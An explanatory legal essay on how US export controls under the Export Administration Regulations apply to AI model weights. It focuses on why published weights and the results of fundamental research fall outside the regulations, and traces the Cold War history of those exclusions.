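# Why US export controls do not reach openly published AI model weights

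## What do US export controls cover, and where do model weights fit in?

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or know-how leave the country. The United States has several such systems, and the most important for artificial intelligence is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian products and "dual-use" products, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The EAR require a company to get a licence before shipping the most advanced AI chips to China, but not before putting an AI model on the internet for anyone, in China or elsewhere, to download. The regulations exclude information and software that are already public, along with the results of research that scientists intend to publish, and a freely downloadable model falls within that exclusion.

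The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that ECRA gives the president the power to regulate exports and requires the president to use it primarily through Commerce. Other agencies run their own controls. The State Department licenses arms exports, the Treasury administers sanctions, and the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle nuclear technology and equipment.

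### Model weights, open and closed

An AI model starts as an architecture, a design for a long series of mathematical operations that its developers write into computer code. Its output is close to meaningless until the developers train it on large quantities of data. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine how heavily the result of each operation counts. Those numbers are the model weights. This description roughly follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the regulation usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which first put weights on the US control list. BIS explained there that weights are worth protecting because training new ones may be much harder than copying a model's architecture and supporting code, which are often public or can be reverse engineered.

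Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run their own copy of the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein defines weights in these terms in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). An *open-weight* model is one whose weights the public can download. The developer of a *closed-weight* model keeps the weights on its own servers and usually sells access over the internet, so customers send questions and get answers without holding the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable is a closed-weight model.

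To single out the most powerful models, the 2025 rule used *training operations*, the number of calculations that go into training. Its control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. According to the National Law Review's summary of the definitions, a parameter was any value the model learned in training, and the count of operations included both pre-training (the long first phase) and any later training. A chip that performs a quadrillion calculations a second would need more than three thousand years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips running without pause would need about 116 days. The count measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

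### Jurisdiction first, then licensing

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on two tests. The jurisdiction test is whether the item is "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), meaning that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over it under those regulations. The licensing test is whether a rule requires a licence to send that item to that destination or user for that purpose. In *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, BIS warns against confusing the two, since many items are subject to the EAR but need no licence.

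US export control jurisdiction covers everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content. For most destinations that share is 25 per cent of the goods' value, though for some sensitive items any amount is enough.

The EAR can also cover items made entirely abroad. Under a *foreign direct product rule*, an item is subject to the EAR if it was made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was a product of such technology. This is how BIS can control an advanced chip that never enters the United States. The 2025 rule extended this approach to models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it covered certain weights that developers abroad produced on advanced chips made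 with US technology.

The usual starting point for licensing is the Commerce Control List. According to a University of Montana guide, the list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with five groups, lettered A to E. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that begins with its category number and group letter, so the "4" in 4E091 stands for computers and the "E" for technology. Anything subject to the EAR but without an entry on the list goes into a residual class, EAR99.

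An item can also need a licence because of what someone will do with it. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule of this kind, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

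All of this machinery presupposes jurisdiction. If neither the item nor the activity is subject to the EAR, the exporter has no obligations under it and can stop reading at Part 734. (The mention of activities matters a little: BIS also regulates certain things Americans do, such as helping a foreign weapons programme, and that authority rests on the conduct.)

The November 2026 rule also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this removed ECCN 4E091, so no entry on the control list now names model weights. Closed weights on a server in California are still subject to the EAR, but they mostly need no licence because they fall under EAR99 unless another entry describes them. BIS could change that with a new entry or a new end-use rule. Neither step would affect weights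 that are already public, because those are not subject to the EAR and its licensing requirements therefore don't apply to them.

### What it takes to export a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the current definitions of the central terms in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2016). An *export* includes an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". A developer that copies its weights from California to a server in Singapore has exported them, even if it owns the server. If it later copies them from Singapore to Brazil, that is a *reexport*, a transfer from one foreign country to another. BIS does not count sending or storing unclassified technology or software as an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and nobody intentionally stores it in an arms-embargoed country. Sending an encrypted backup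 of the weights abroad may therefore not be an export.

The EAR can apply even when nothing crosses a border. A *release* happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. A release inside the United States is a *deemed export*, which BIS treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If weights count as technology, an AI company in San Francisco that gives an Indian engineer on a work visa access to its weights has exported them to India. US permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose. Rozenshtein points out that because a closed model's weights never leave the company's servers, a control on them would not affect ordinary users but would restrict the company's own foreign staff, who may include the researchers it needs to fix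 whatever worried the government.

Answering a prompt is much harder to classify. Someone in Paris who queries a closed model receives only the answer. The 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not obviously cover such use.

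The Commerce Department nonetheless ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. One argument for the order is *distillation*: a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the model itself. The Harvard Law Review essay reasonably replies that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet BIS has never treated giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Another argument is that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. That may well be true of particular answers, but it is a weak justification for banning all of them, including harmless ones such as recipes.

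Open weights raise none of these doubts. When a person in Paris downloads them from an American server, the whole model is transmitted out of the United States, which is an export on any reading of the definition. Whether the controls apply therefore depends on the exclusion.

### Are weights technology or software?

The deemed-export example depends on the assumption that weights are "technology". The EAR sorts intangible things into technology and software, and neither term was written with trained models in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, directly or after conversion. Weights are numbers rather than instructions, and separate code reads them and does the arithmetic. Technology is information, in any form, necessary for the development, production, use, operation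 or repair of an item, and the agency's examples include formulae and tables. Weights are necessary to operate a model and could be described as a very long table. But the fit is awkward, because technology in this sense normally means know-how about a product, like the blueprint for a machine, whereas the weights are most of the product.

In 2025, BIS classified model weights as technology under entry 4E091, although its explanation of the AI Diffusion Rule described AI models as "software programs". The two positions are consistent if the model is the program and the weights are information needed to run it. Rozenshtein considers the weights "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that they are "probably" technology. Now that 4E091 has been removed, no entry on the list settles whether weights are technology or software.

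Whether weights count as technology or software matters because the deemed-export rule applies to technology and source code "but not object code". Source code is the form of a program that people write and read, and object code is the form the machine executes. If weights are technology, showing them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is a deemed export, and the company needs a licence whenever a control applies to them. If they are software, they look far more like object code, since nobody writes them by hand or can read them. The company could then give the engineer a complete copy, and no export would take place until the weights left the country. Weights might also be neither software nor technology. Under a note to § 734.3, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, with a narrow exception for the rules on foreign boycotts. On that reading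 the EAR would not cover closed models either, which is a good reason to doubt that BIS would ever accept it.

For open weights the puzzle has little practical effect, because the exclusion for published material applies to technology and software alike.

### What the EAR leaves out

That exclusion sits in § 734.3. Paragraph (a) contains the sweeping claims to jurisdiction, and it opens with an exception for whatever paragraph (b) removes. Some of what paragraph (b) removes belongs to other agencies, such as the weapons that the State Department controls. Some of it is old-fashioned printed and recorded matter: books, newspapers, maps, sheet music, films, even children's painting books. Paragraph (b)(3) then takes out information and software that:

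- are published, as § 734.7 defines the word;
- arise during, or result from, fundamental research, as § 734.8 defines it;
- reach students through a catalogue course at an academic institution, or its teaching laboratory;
- appear in patents or published patent applications, or are for certain work on technical standards;
- are non-proprietary descriptions of systems;
- are telemetry data of a kind that the control list defines in its space and aerospace category.

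An item needs to meet only one of these descriptions. The two relevant to a trained model are published material and fundamental research.

An exclusion is also stronger than a *licence exception*, which lets an exporter go ahead without a licence but leaves the item within BIS's jurisdiction and usually attaches conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule had a licence exception that let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights, except to places under an arms embargo. The exclusion in paragraph (b)(3) has no list of approved companies or forbidden countries.

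## When does a model count as published, or as fundamental research?

Model weights can fall outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if someone has published them, or if they come from research whose results the researchers are free to publish and intend to publish. These exclusions differ mainly in timing. The publication exclusion applies once the public can get the weights, whereas the research exclusion can apply from the first day of training. A company that plans an open release but has not yet made it will often qualify for neither exclusion.

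Most of the current wording comes from *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the final rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also replied to public comments. BIS's FAQs of the same title (2016) then applied the wording to situations that commenters had raised. Neither document discusses AI models, so anyone applying them to weights has to reason by analogy from their examples of doctoral theses, conference papers and factory tours.

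### What counts as published

Under § 734.7(a) of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology or software is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

"Unclassified" here means not classified under Executive Order 13526, the government's formal system of secrecy, so even a company's closely guarded trade secret is unclassified.

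Public availability depends on whether people can get the material, not on how many do. BIS gives the example of an otherwise unpublished doctoral thesis on a controlled technology, which counts as published if it is readily available in the university library but not if it is only somewhere else in the institution. By the same logic, weights that researchers keep on a department's server and send out on request are probably not published. But Section 734.7 sets no minimum audience or duration. When BIS proposed the definition in 2015, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because the site could be obscure and the posting brief, and another warned of intentional abuse. In the final rule, BIS replied only that whatever meets the definition is not subject to the EAR.

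BIS says that the phrase about restrictions does not cover copyright or ordinary property rights in the physical medium. If it did, hardly any book in a shop would count as published. BIS does not list the restrictions that do count, but a promise to keep the material confidential is the obvious candidate.

The definition then gives five forms of publication, introduced by "such as", so the list is illustrative:

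- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the information;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can generally attend;
- unlimited distribution in any other form, including posting on an internet site available to the public;
- sending work to certain people with the intention that it will become public if accepted for publication or presentation.

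An ordinary open-weight release counts as published because the weights are posted on the internet. The release need not be free. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) treated a technical handbook as subject to the EAR because it cost about $500 to publish and sold for $15,000, well above the cost of reproduction and distribution, but the present wording on subscriptions has no such price test. A developer could in principle sell its weights to anyone, and they would still count as published as long as buyers were free to pass them on.

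Work sent out for possible publication also counts as published, even though the public has not yet seen it. It can go to co-authors, editors or reviewers, whether domestic or foreign, to researchers conducting fundamental research, or to the organisers of open conferences. The work can be a manuscript, a "computer-readable dataset", an algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge". Weights plausibly fit that last phrase, though BIS has not applied it to them.

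Section 734.7 has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that make guns, neither of which describes model weights as such.

The exclusion applies separately to each thing a developer might release. If a company posts its weights but keeps its training code and methods private, the code and methods remain subject to the EAR. Offering a chatbot that anyone can use does not publish the model behind it, because the public gets its answers but not its weights.

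### What counts as fundamental research

BIS defines fundamental research in § 734.8 as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community". The researchers must also have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Technology or software that arises during such research, or results from it, is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. This exclusion can cover a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) as well as the finished model, because it includes what arises during research.

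BIS's 2015 proposal for the section mentioned only "technology". Thirty-two commenters objected, many of them arguing that researchers may write their findings in computer language as well as in English. BIS agreed and added software throughout, so it makes no difference here whether a model's weights are technology or software. BIS refused a request from two commenters to exclude physical products of research too. In its FAQs, it gives the example of a British and American university project on Marburg virus, in which the teams can exchange methods and results freely but need a licence to send virus samples to Britain. Similarly, if a laboratory trains a model on controlled chips, the weights may be outside the EAR, but the chips are still subject to it.

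BIS judges intent to publish by freedom to publish. Under § 734.8(b), researchers intend to publish their results to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction. Three kinds of review before publication leave that freedom intact:

- a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily;
- a sponsor's review solely to catch proprietary information that the sponsor itself supplied;
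- for scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres, whatever appropriate system the agency or centre has set up to control what they release.

BIS says that research no longer qualifies for the fundamental research exclusion if the sponsor will consider keeping the new results as trade secrets, even if the sponsor would need the researcher's cooperation to do so.

Researchers can accept some national-security restrictions and still keep the exclusion if they comply with them. BIS describes a contract under which the Defense Department has ninety days to review papers and must approve any foreign nationals on the project. Exports consistent with those terms are outside the EAR. A researcher who breaks the terms by privately sharing results with a foreign colleague loses the exclusion and may face criminal penalties. Work that researchers voluntarily submit for US government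 review before publication also counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with that review. A university group therefore doesn't lose the exclusion merely by letting a federal agency test its model before release.

Researchers, or their institution or company, can also end the exclusion by deciding to keep a result restricted or proprietary. That result then becomes subject to the EAR. BIS applies this only to what they hold back. If a group publishes a paper about a model but withholds the weights because they seem dangerous, the weights become subject to the EAR but the paper does not. The change isn't retroactive, so copies the group has already sent abroad needed no licence, but later ones might. If the group lifts every restriction, the exclusion covers the weights again.

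### The university laboratory and the company

BIS presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental, but work that fails the § 734.8 test is subject to the EAR wherever it takes place. A university group with no restrictive contracts will usually pass. It can employ a foreign graduate student on the project without a licence. It can also discuss unpublished results with a visiting Chinese scientist or in China, or correspond about them with an Iranian expert, even if the technology would otherwise need a licence for every country except Canada. BIS advises assuming that Chinese colleagues will be "debriefed later about anything of potential military value".

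An academic group that is free to publish its model's weights, and intends to, can therefore send an unreleased checkpoint to a collaborator in Beijing without the EAR applying. BIS has never said this about weights specifically, but it follows from the inclusion of software and from the answers on unpublished results.

Under a note to § 734.8, the fundamental research exclusion does not cover controlled material released to researchers for use in their work. Suppose an AI company lends its closed weights to a university safety team under a confidentiality agreement. The team's findings may be fundamental research, but the weights remain subject to the EAR, and giving a foreign student access to them may be a deemed export. If the company instead allowed the university to publish the weights, BIS would not treat sharing them with the team as a transaction subject to the EAR.

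Companies can do fundamental research too. BIS says the test is the type of research and "the intent and freedom to publish it", and that the kind of institution is in principle irrelevant. Its example is a scientist in a corporation's basic-research laboratory who works on high-powered lasers and wants to compare results with a colleague from Vietnam. If the corporation reviews papers so that it can withhold results, the scientist may need a licence. If the corporation has already cleared the results and the scientist intends to publish them, the exclusion applies even before publication.

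Most companies that release open weights are probably in the same position as the laser scientist's employer before clearance. They train and test a model, then senior managers decide whether to release it. Because the managers can withhold the weights, on BIS's reasoning the weights are subject to the EAR until the managers approve their release. An unattractive side effect is that a company that keeps the option of holding back a dangerous model has a weaker claim to the research exclusion than one that promised from the start to publish the results.

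Even a firm promise to publish might not be enough, because the results must be of a kind that is "ordinarily" published. It is unclear whether a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is research or product development. It is also unclear whose practice determines what is ordinary, since some developers routinely publish weights and others never do. BIS's answers weigh against a strict reading because they emphasize intent and freedom to publish, but they were about scientific papers, so the question is not settled.

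### Registration forms and restrictive licences

Some developers ask people to fill in a form before they download a model. BIS has not ruled on web forms, but its answers about physical places are a fair guide. A library that controls entry to prevent theft is still open to the public. A conference is still open if it charges a fee reasonably related to its costs, or if it limits numbers by admitting those who apply first or choosing attendees for their relevant scientific competence. BIS says a factory tour can be a form of publication if it is "truly open to all members of the public, including your competitors".

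A form that collects a name and an email address and then unlocks the download for everyone should therefore make no difference. A release that requires manual approval is less certain to count as published. If the developer accepts any qualified researcher, it can cite the conference rule, though that rule might not apply to a website. If it turns away rivals or applicants from particular countries, it is hard to describe the weights as available to the public. The conference rule also requires that attendees be allowed to take notes, and the equivalent for a download is being able to keep the file and share it. If approved applicants must promise not to share the weights, the release fails the test in § 734.7, no matter how freely the developer grants approval.

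A licence term that bans using a model to design weapons restricts use, but someone who accepts it can still give the weights to anyone. On the wording of § 734.7, which is about restrictions on *dissemination*, those weights are published. Encryption guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers some support. It lists free apps posted online and free downloads of mass-market software as common examples of publicly available items, and such programs generally come with terms limiting what users may do. The guidance doesn't discuss those terms, however, so it is evidence only of the agency's general attitude. BIS also said in 2025, when explaining the AI Diffusion Rule, that its "general practice" was to require no export licence for open-weight models, many of which came with conditions on use.

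Licence terms that exclude some people are harder to reconcile with the definition of "published". If the file is on an open website but the licence requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, the public can still get the weights, and BIS would struggle to argue otherwise. A licence that forbids users to give copies to anyone in China, however, plainly restricts further dissemination. The developer could reply that this restriction rests on its copyright, which BIS has said doesn't count as a restriction. That argument seems too broad, because a company could write almost any secrecy agreement for software as a limited permission to copy, and the rule's words about restrictions would then have little effect. And if copyright turned out not to protect weights, the restriction would rest on contract alone, which BIS's answer doesn't mention.

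So a cautious developer that bars redistribution to China may have a weaker claim to the exclusion than one that imposes no conditions. It also can't easily confirm in advance whether the exclusion applies, because under § 734.3(d) nobody may rely on BIS's classifications or advisory opinions as determinations that an item is subject to the EAR.

### Copies that leave the developer before release

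Developers often share a model before its public release. A chip company may need time to make it run well on its chips, or a customer may want to build a product in time for the launch. These copies are not available to the public, and the recipients have usually agreed to keep them confidential. Under the text of § 734.7, they are unpublished, and sending one abroad is an export of something subject to the EAR.

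The contrary argument relies on older wording. The regulations once excluded software that was "already published or will be published", a phrase that appears in the *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) by COGR, an association of research universities, and is still in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Under that wording, a firm release date might have been enough. Section 734.3(b)(3) now excludes only what is "published". A developer could argue that the future tense still has effect, because BIS described its 2016 definition as having the same scope as the old one. That argument is reasonable but risky to rely on. BIS's more recent formula, in its 2016 FAQs, covers technology that is already published or that is "made public by the transaction in question", and giving a partner an advance copy does not make the model public.

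The same formula helps when a developer sends weights to a hosting company. BIS has said that an author does not need a licence to send a paper on controlled technology to a publisher abroad, because the planned publication would make the results public. A developer that sends weights to a foreign website for posting is doing much the same thing. The comparison is less convincing if the site will hold the file privately for weeks while the developer decides whether to publish, and it fails if the recipient is a cloud company that will sell access to the model without letting anyone download it. A developer can avoid the problem by sending the file under end-to-end encryption that meets BIS's conditions and supplying the key on the day of release.

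A developer may share weights with foreign colleagues if the project is fundamental research, because the weights are then already outside the EAR. Otherwise, the developer may still send them to a co-author, a journal's reviewer or the organiser of an open conference as part of a genuine submission. A company could not make a commercial partner a co-author by adding its name to a paper that nobody intends to submit.

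### Leaked and stolen weights

Section 734.7 refers to material that "has been made available to the public" and does not specify by whom. A commenter on the 2015 proposal noticed that the definition seemed to leave out information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and said that other laws and regulations dealt with such cases.

If an employee or a hacker leaks a company's weights on a public website, the better reading seems to be the literal one, that weights are published once anyone can download them, whoever posted them. The opposing view is that a thief can't remove the owner's restrictions, so the weights remain restricted wherever they are. But BIS's reply to the commenter would be strange if the agency believed that the EAR still controlled every copy. BIS has also explained, when discussing patents, that it is impossible to impose export controls on information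 that anyone can take from the public record and pass on, and that is just as true of leaked files. Still, BIS has declined to address the case, so it has not decided the question.

The person responsible for the leak has less protection. Under § 734.15(b), anyone who causes the release of technology or software needs the same authorisation as for exporting it. BIS explained in 2016 that this makes someone who hacks a database responsible for the release, not the "unwitting victim" of the hack. A hacker who copies weights to a server abroad has exported them before posting them, and has broken the EAR if that export needed a licence. An employee who posts them directly to a public site might argue that the posting was the publication. BIS has told researchers that they may export conference papers "even if the release of the paper violates any agreements" with a government sponsor, which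 suggests that a breach of contract doesn't stop something from being published. But that answer was about authors and their own papers, and it would be a stretch to apply it to an employee who takes a company's main asset.

If someone steals a model's weights and keeps them or sells them to a foreign government, the public never gets access, so the weights remain subject to the EAR.

### Private versions of a published model

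Anyone can *fine-tune* an open-weight model by training it further on their own data, which produces a new set of weights. If an American bank fine-tunes a published model and keeps the new weights to itself, those weights are unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR, though the original model remains outside it.

A BIS answer about aircraft parts shows how it might separate the original weights from the changes made by fine-tuning. When a company redesigns a civil aircraft switch for use in a military aircraft, the technology common to both switches keeps its old classification, and only the technology required to turn one into the other gets the new, stricter one. Some fine-tuning can be divided in the same way, because developers can store the changes in a small separate file and use it alongside the original weights. The original weights can still be sent anywhere, while the small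 file is subject to the EAR. When fine-tuning alters most of the numbers in the model, the changes can't be separated so cleanly, and it is sensible to treat the whole new file as unpublished.

The AI Diffusion Rule's control covered modified versions of open-weight models only if the extra training exceeded a set amount, according to the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). Now that the rule is gone, such versions mostly need no licence.

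A French company that fine-tunes a published American model in France has little reason to worry about US export controls. When BIS measures the controlled US content of a foreign-made item, it counts only US items that would need a licence to go to the destination country, and published weights don't need one.

### From training to release

A company in the US might train a large model and hope to release the weights, but reserve the right not to. At present it would seldom need a licence for the weights, but BIS could add a licence requirement at any stage when they are subject to the EAR.

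| Stage | EAR status of the weights | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Training is under way and managers may still keep the model closed | Subject to the EAR | Fairly firm: BIS's answers on company review point this way |
| An Indian engineer on a work visa opens a checkpoint in the Oregon office | Subject to the EAR, and a deemed export if weights are technology | Unsettled: BIS's definitions do not clearly classify weights |
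| A partner in Taiwan receives a copy under a confidentiality agreement | Subject to the EAR, and an export | Firm on the current text |
| Managers approve the release and leave staff free to publish | Outside the EAR if the training was fundamental research, otherwise still subject to it | Unsettled: BIS has not said whether commercial training qualifies |
| A hosting company in France receives a copy to post that day | Probably outside the EAR | Interpretation, from BIS's answer on foreign publishers |
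| The weights go up on a public website with no limits on sharing | Not subject to the EAR | Firm: § 734.7(a)(4) |
| A user in Brazil downloads the weights and sends them to China | Not subject to the EAR | Firm: the published weights are the same wherever they go |
| The company fine-tunes a private version for one customer | The new weights are subject to the EAR | Firm in principle, less so for the part they share with the original |

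Nothing in § 734.7 makes publication retroactive. If the copy for the Taiwanese partner had needed a licence, the public release weeks later would not excuse the company for sending it without one.

If a university group trained the same model under no restrictive contracts and had already decided to publish it, the weights would be outside the EAR from the start. The group could show checkpoints to the Indian engineer or send them to Taiwan before release, as long as nobody had to accept limits on publishing them. If the group grew worried about the model and decided to withhold it, the weights would become subject to the EAR at that point.

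## Why does the law leave published information alone?

The exclusions for published information and fundamental research took shape during the Cold War, when US officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons. Scientists answered that secrecy would hurt American research more than it hurt the Soviet military. Government lawyers warned that the Constitution ruled out much of the licensing officials were considering. Both groups also saw that licensing cannot stop foreigners from reading material that is already in American libraries.

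The scientific argument covers research not yet published, and the constitutional argument covers people who want to publish. The practical argument applies only after publication, so it is not a reason to allow the first release.

### The quarrel over university research

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 article in Physics Today, dates Washington's debate over restraints on scientific communication to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In March 1982 the Defense Department and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, agreed to set up a panel on the question. The National Academies published the panel's findings that year as *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually called the Corson report after the panel's chairman, Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University.

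By then, the National Academies reported, university researchers with Defense Department contracts in microelectronics had learned that export controls would apply to their results, and scientists had withdrawn papers from international meetings at short notice at the government's insistence. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and listed academics' wish to be free of regulation among the weaknesses it exploited. Officials also had the now familiar worry that the government could no longer rely on secrecy rules and contract terms to control research with military uses, because private companies were paying for more and more of it.

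The panel's nineteen members included a former director of the National Security Agency and two former under secretaries, and intelligence agencies gave them secret briefings, so the panel was not simply representing professors' interests. Its terms of reference listed artificial intelligence among the suggested fields to examine, alongside cryptology and very fast integrated circuits.

The panel found that technology was leaking to the Soviet Union on a serious scale, mostly through equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and third countries. In the cases it examined closely, nobody showed it a critical loss that came directly from open scientific communication. The National Academies explained this partly by noting that published papers report results but seldom convey *know-how*, the practical skill of making something work, which people acquire by working alongside those who have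 it. Soviet weapons designers were also conservative and cut off from Soviet scientists, so even useful findings reached them slowly.

The panel therefore argued for "security by accomplishment" over security by secrecy. Open publication exposes mistakes to the best critics anywhere and saves researchers from working on outdated ideas. Controls would drive talented people out of the fields that mattered most to defence. The panel cited the transistor, where free circulation of information in the early 1950s helped American companies dominate electronics. The Soviet Union would read the same papers, but American industry would turn them into products faster. The panel admitted that relying on this advantage carried a risk.

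The bet had limits. The panel would have allowed restrictions on university research in a technology that met all of these tests:

- it is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short;
- it has identifiable direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
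- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If government-supported work would demonstrably lead to military products soon, the panel wanted the government to consider classifying it (making it formally secret). For the few remaining cases, it proposed research contract terms that would let an agency bar citizens of named countries from a project and give the agency 60 days to seek changes to a manuscript, but not let it veto publication. The panel opposed using the EAR for this purpose in government-funded university research.

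### Classify it or leave it alone

The White House study directive *Scientific Communication and National Security* (December 1982) assigned an interagency group to work on the report. The group was supposed to produce a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. Almost three years later, President Reagan issued a directive that favored openness instead.

That directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), is better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary work and from "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization". The products of fundamental research are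 to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies are to impose it by classifying the work, and they have to consider doing so before they award a grant.

Classification is a demanding choice for an agency because it bars everyone without authorisation, including Americans. Universities favour it in large part for that reason, since an agency can't quietly attach lesser restrictions to a large body of ordinary research.

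NSDD-189 offers only limited protection, though. It covers only federally funded research, and a later president can withdraw it. Its ban on other restrictions also has an exception for whatever "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide, and the export control acts are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a contemporary article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The policy has nonetheless lasted, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in May 2010 (Aftergood 2010, *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*).

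A company that trains a model with its own money does not benefit directly from NSDD-189. It can benefit only through the EAR, whose definition of fundamental research does not require federal funding.

### The Justice Department's warnings

The constitutional argument began with cryptography. Academic interest in codes grew in the 1970s and ran into government controls on what researchers could circulate, including at open scientific meetings, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, examined the problem for Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. (Press was president of the National Academy of Sciences by the time of the Corson report.)

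The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on arms exports, then covered cryptography and required a licence before anyone communicated cryptographic information to a foreigner. According to the summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the office concluded that this requirement was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a scheme that stops speech before publication, because it lacked meaningful safeguards. But the office thought a licensing scheme might be constitutional if it had precise standards and required the government to obtain prompt court review whenever it refused a licence.

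Three years later, the office divided transfers of technical information by the speaker's relationship to the foreign recipient. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) relied on a case about Edler Industries, an American aerospace company that had contracted to give a French firm technical help and carried on after the State Department refused a licence. The appeals court held that the government could require a licence for such help if the exporter had reason to know that the recipient would use it for arms. The help was part of a business transaction, much as a map given to a bank robber is part of the robbery. Sales promotion also received little protection. But the office thought that the government could not require a licence for a university lecture, or for an engineer's chat with foreign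 friends, merely on the suspicion that somebody might take the information abroad and misuse it.

The office applied the same reasoning to the EAR later that month. The Commerce Department had drafted rules that required no individual licence for public data, basic research or most classroom teaching, but required one for applied research. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981) objected that applied research deserved full First Amendment protection and that the distinction between basic and applied research was too thin. Under the draft rules, a professor might have needed a licence before teaching foreign students something useful for overhauling certain computer chips. The office suggested that the government could more easily punish harmful disclosures afterwards. If Commerce insisted on licensing in advance,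 the office said, it should limit the requirement to disclosures very likely to cause grave harm, such as giving an adversary data with direct military uses.

These opinions are legal advice, which courts do not have to follow. They were still influential because in them the government's own lawyers told two export agencies to narrow their rules.

### What a licence can't take back

The practical argument appears in both sets of documents. The National Academies observed that information available in the United States is, in practice, also available abroad, and recommended a standing exemption from licensing for such information when it is unclassified. The panel added that controls would close only one of many channels.

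The Justice Department reached the same conclusion when the State Department wanted to stop one agency from releasing another agency's information and thereby freeing it for export. In a footnote to its *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the Justice Department doubted that the change would work, because it did not know how the government could "recapture" information after such a release. Once information was in the public domain, it wrote, "we cannot conceive of circumstances in which its export could be constitutionally restricted". The practical objection supports the constitutional one, because a restriction that achieves nothing is very hard to justify as a limit on speech.

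### The regulations of 1996 and 2016

The Commerce Department's 1981 draft let exporters send public information under a *general licence*, a permission that anyone could use without applying. When the department rewrote the EAR in March 1996, it put published information and fundamental research outside the regulations. The State Department's 1984 draft had made a similar change, dealing with public-domain material in the definition of what the rules covered rather than in a list of exemptions. The U.S. Department of Justice saw no practical difference in coverage, although the two approaches differ in form, as a licence exception differs from an exclusion.

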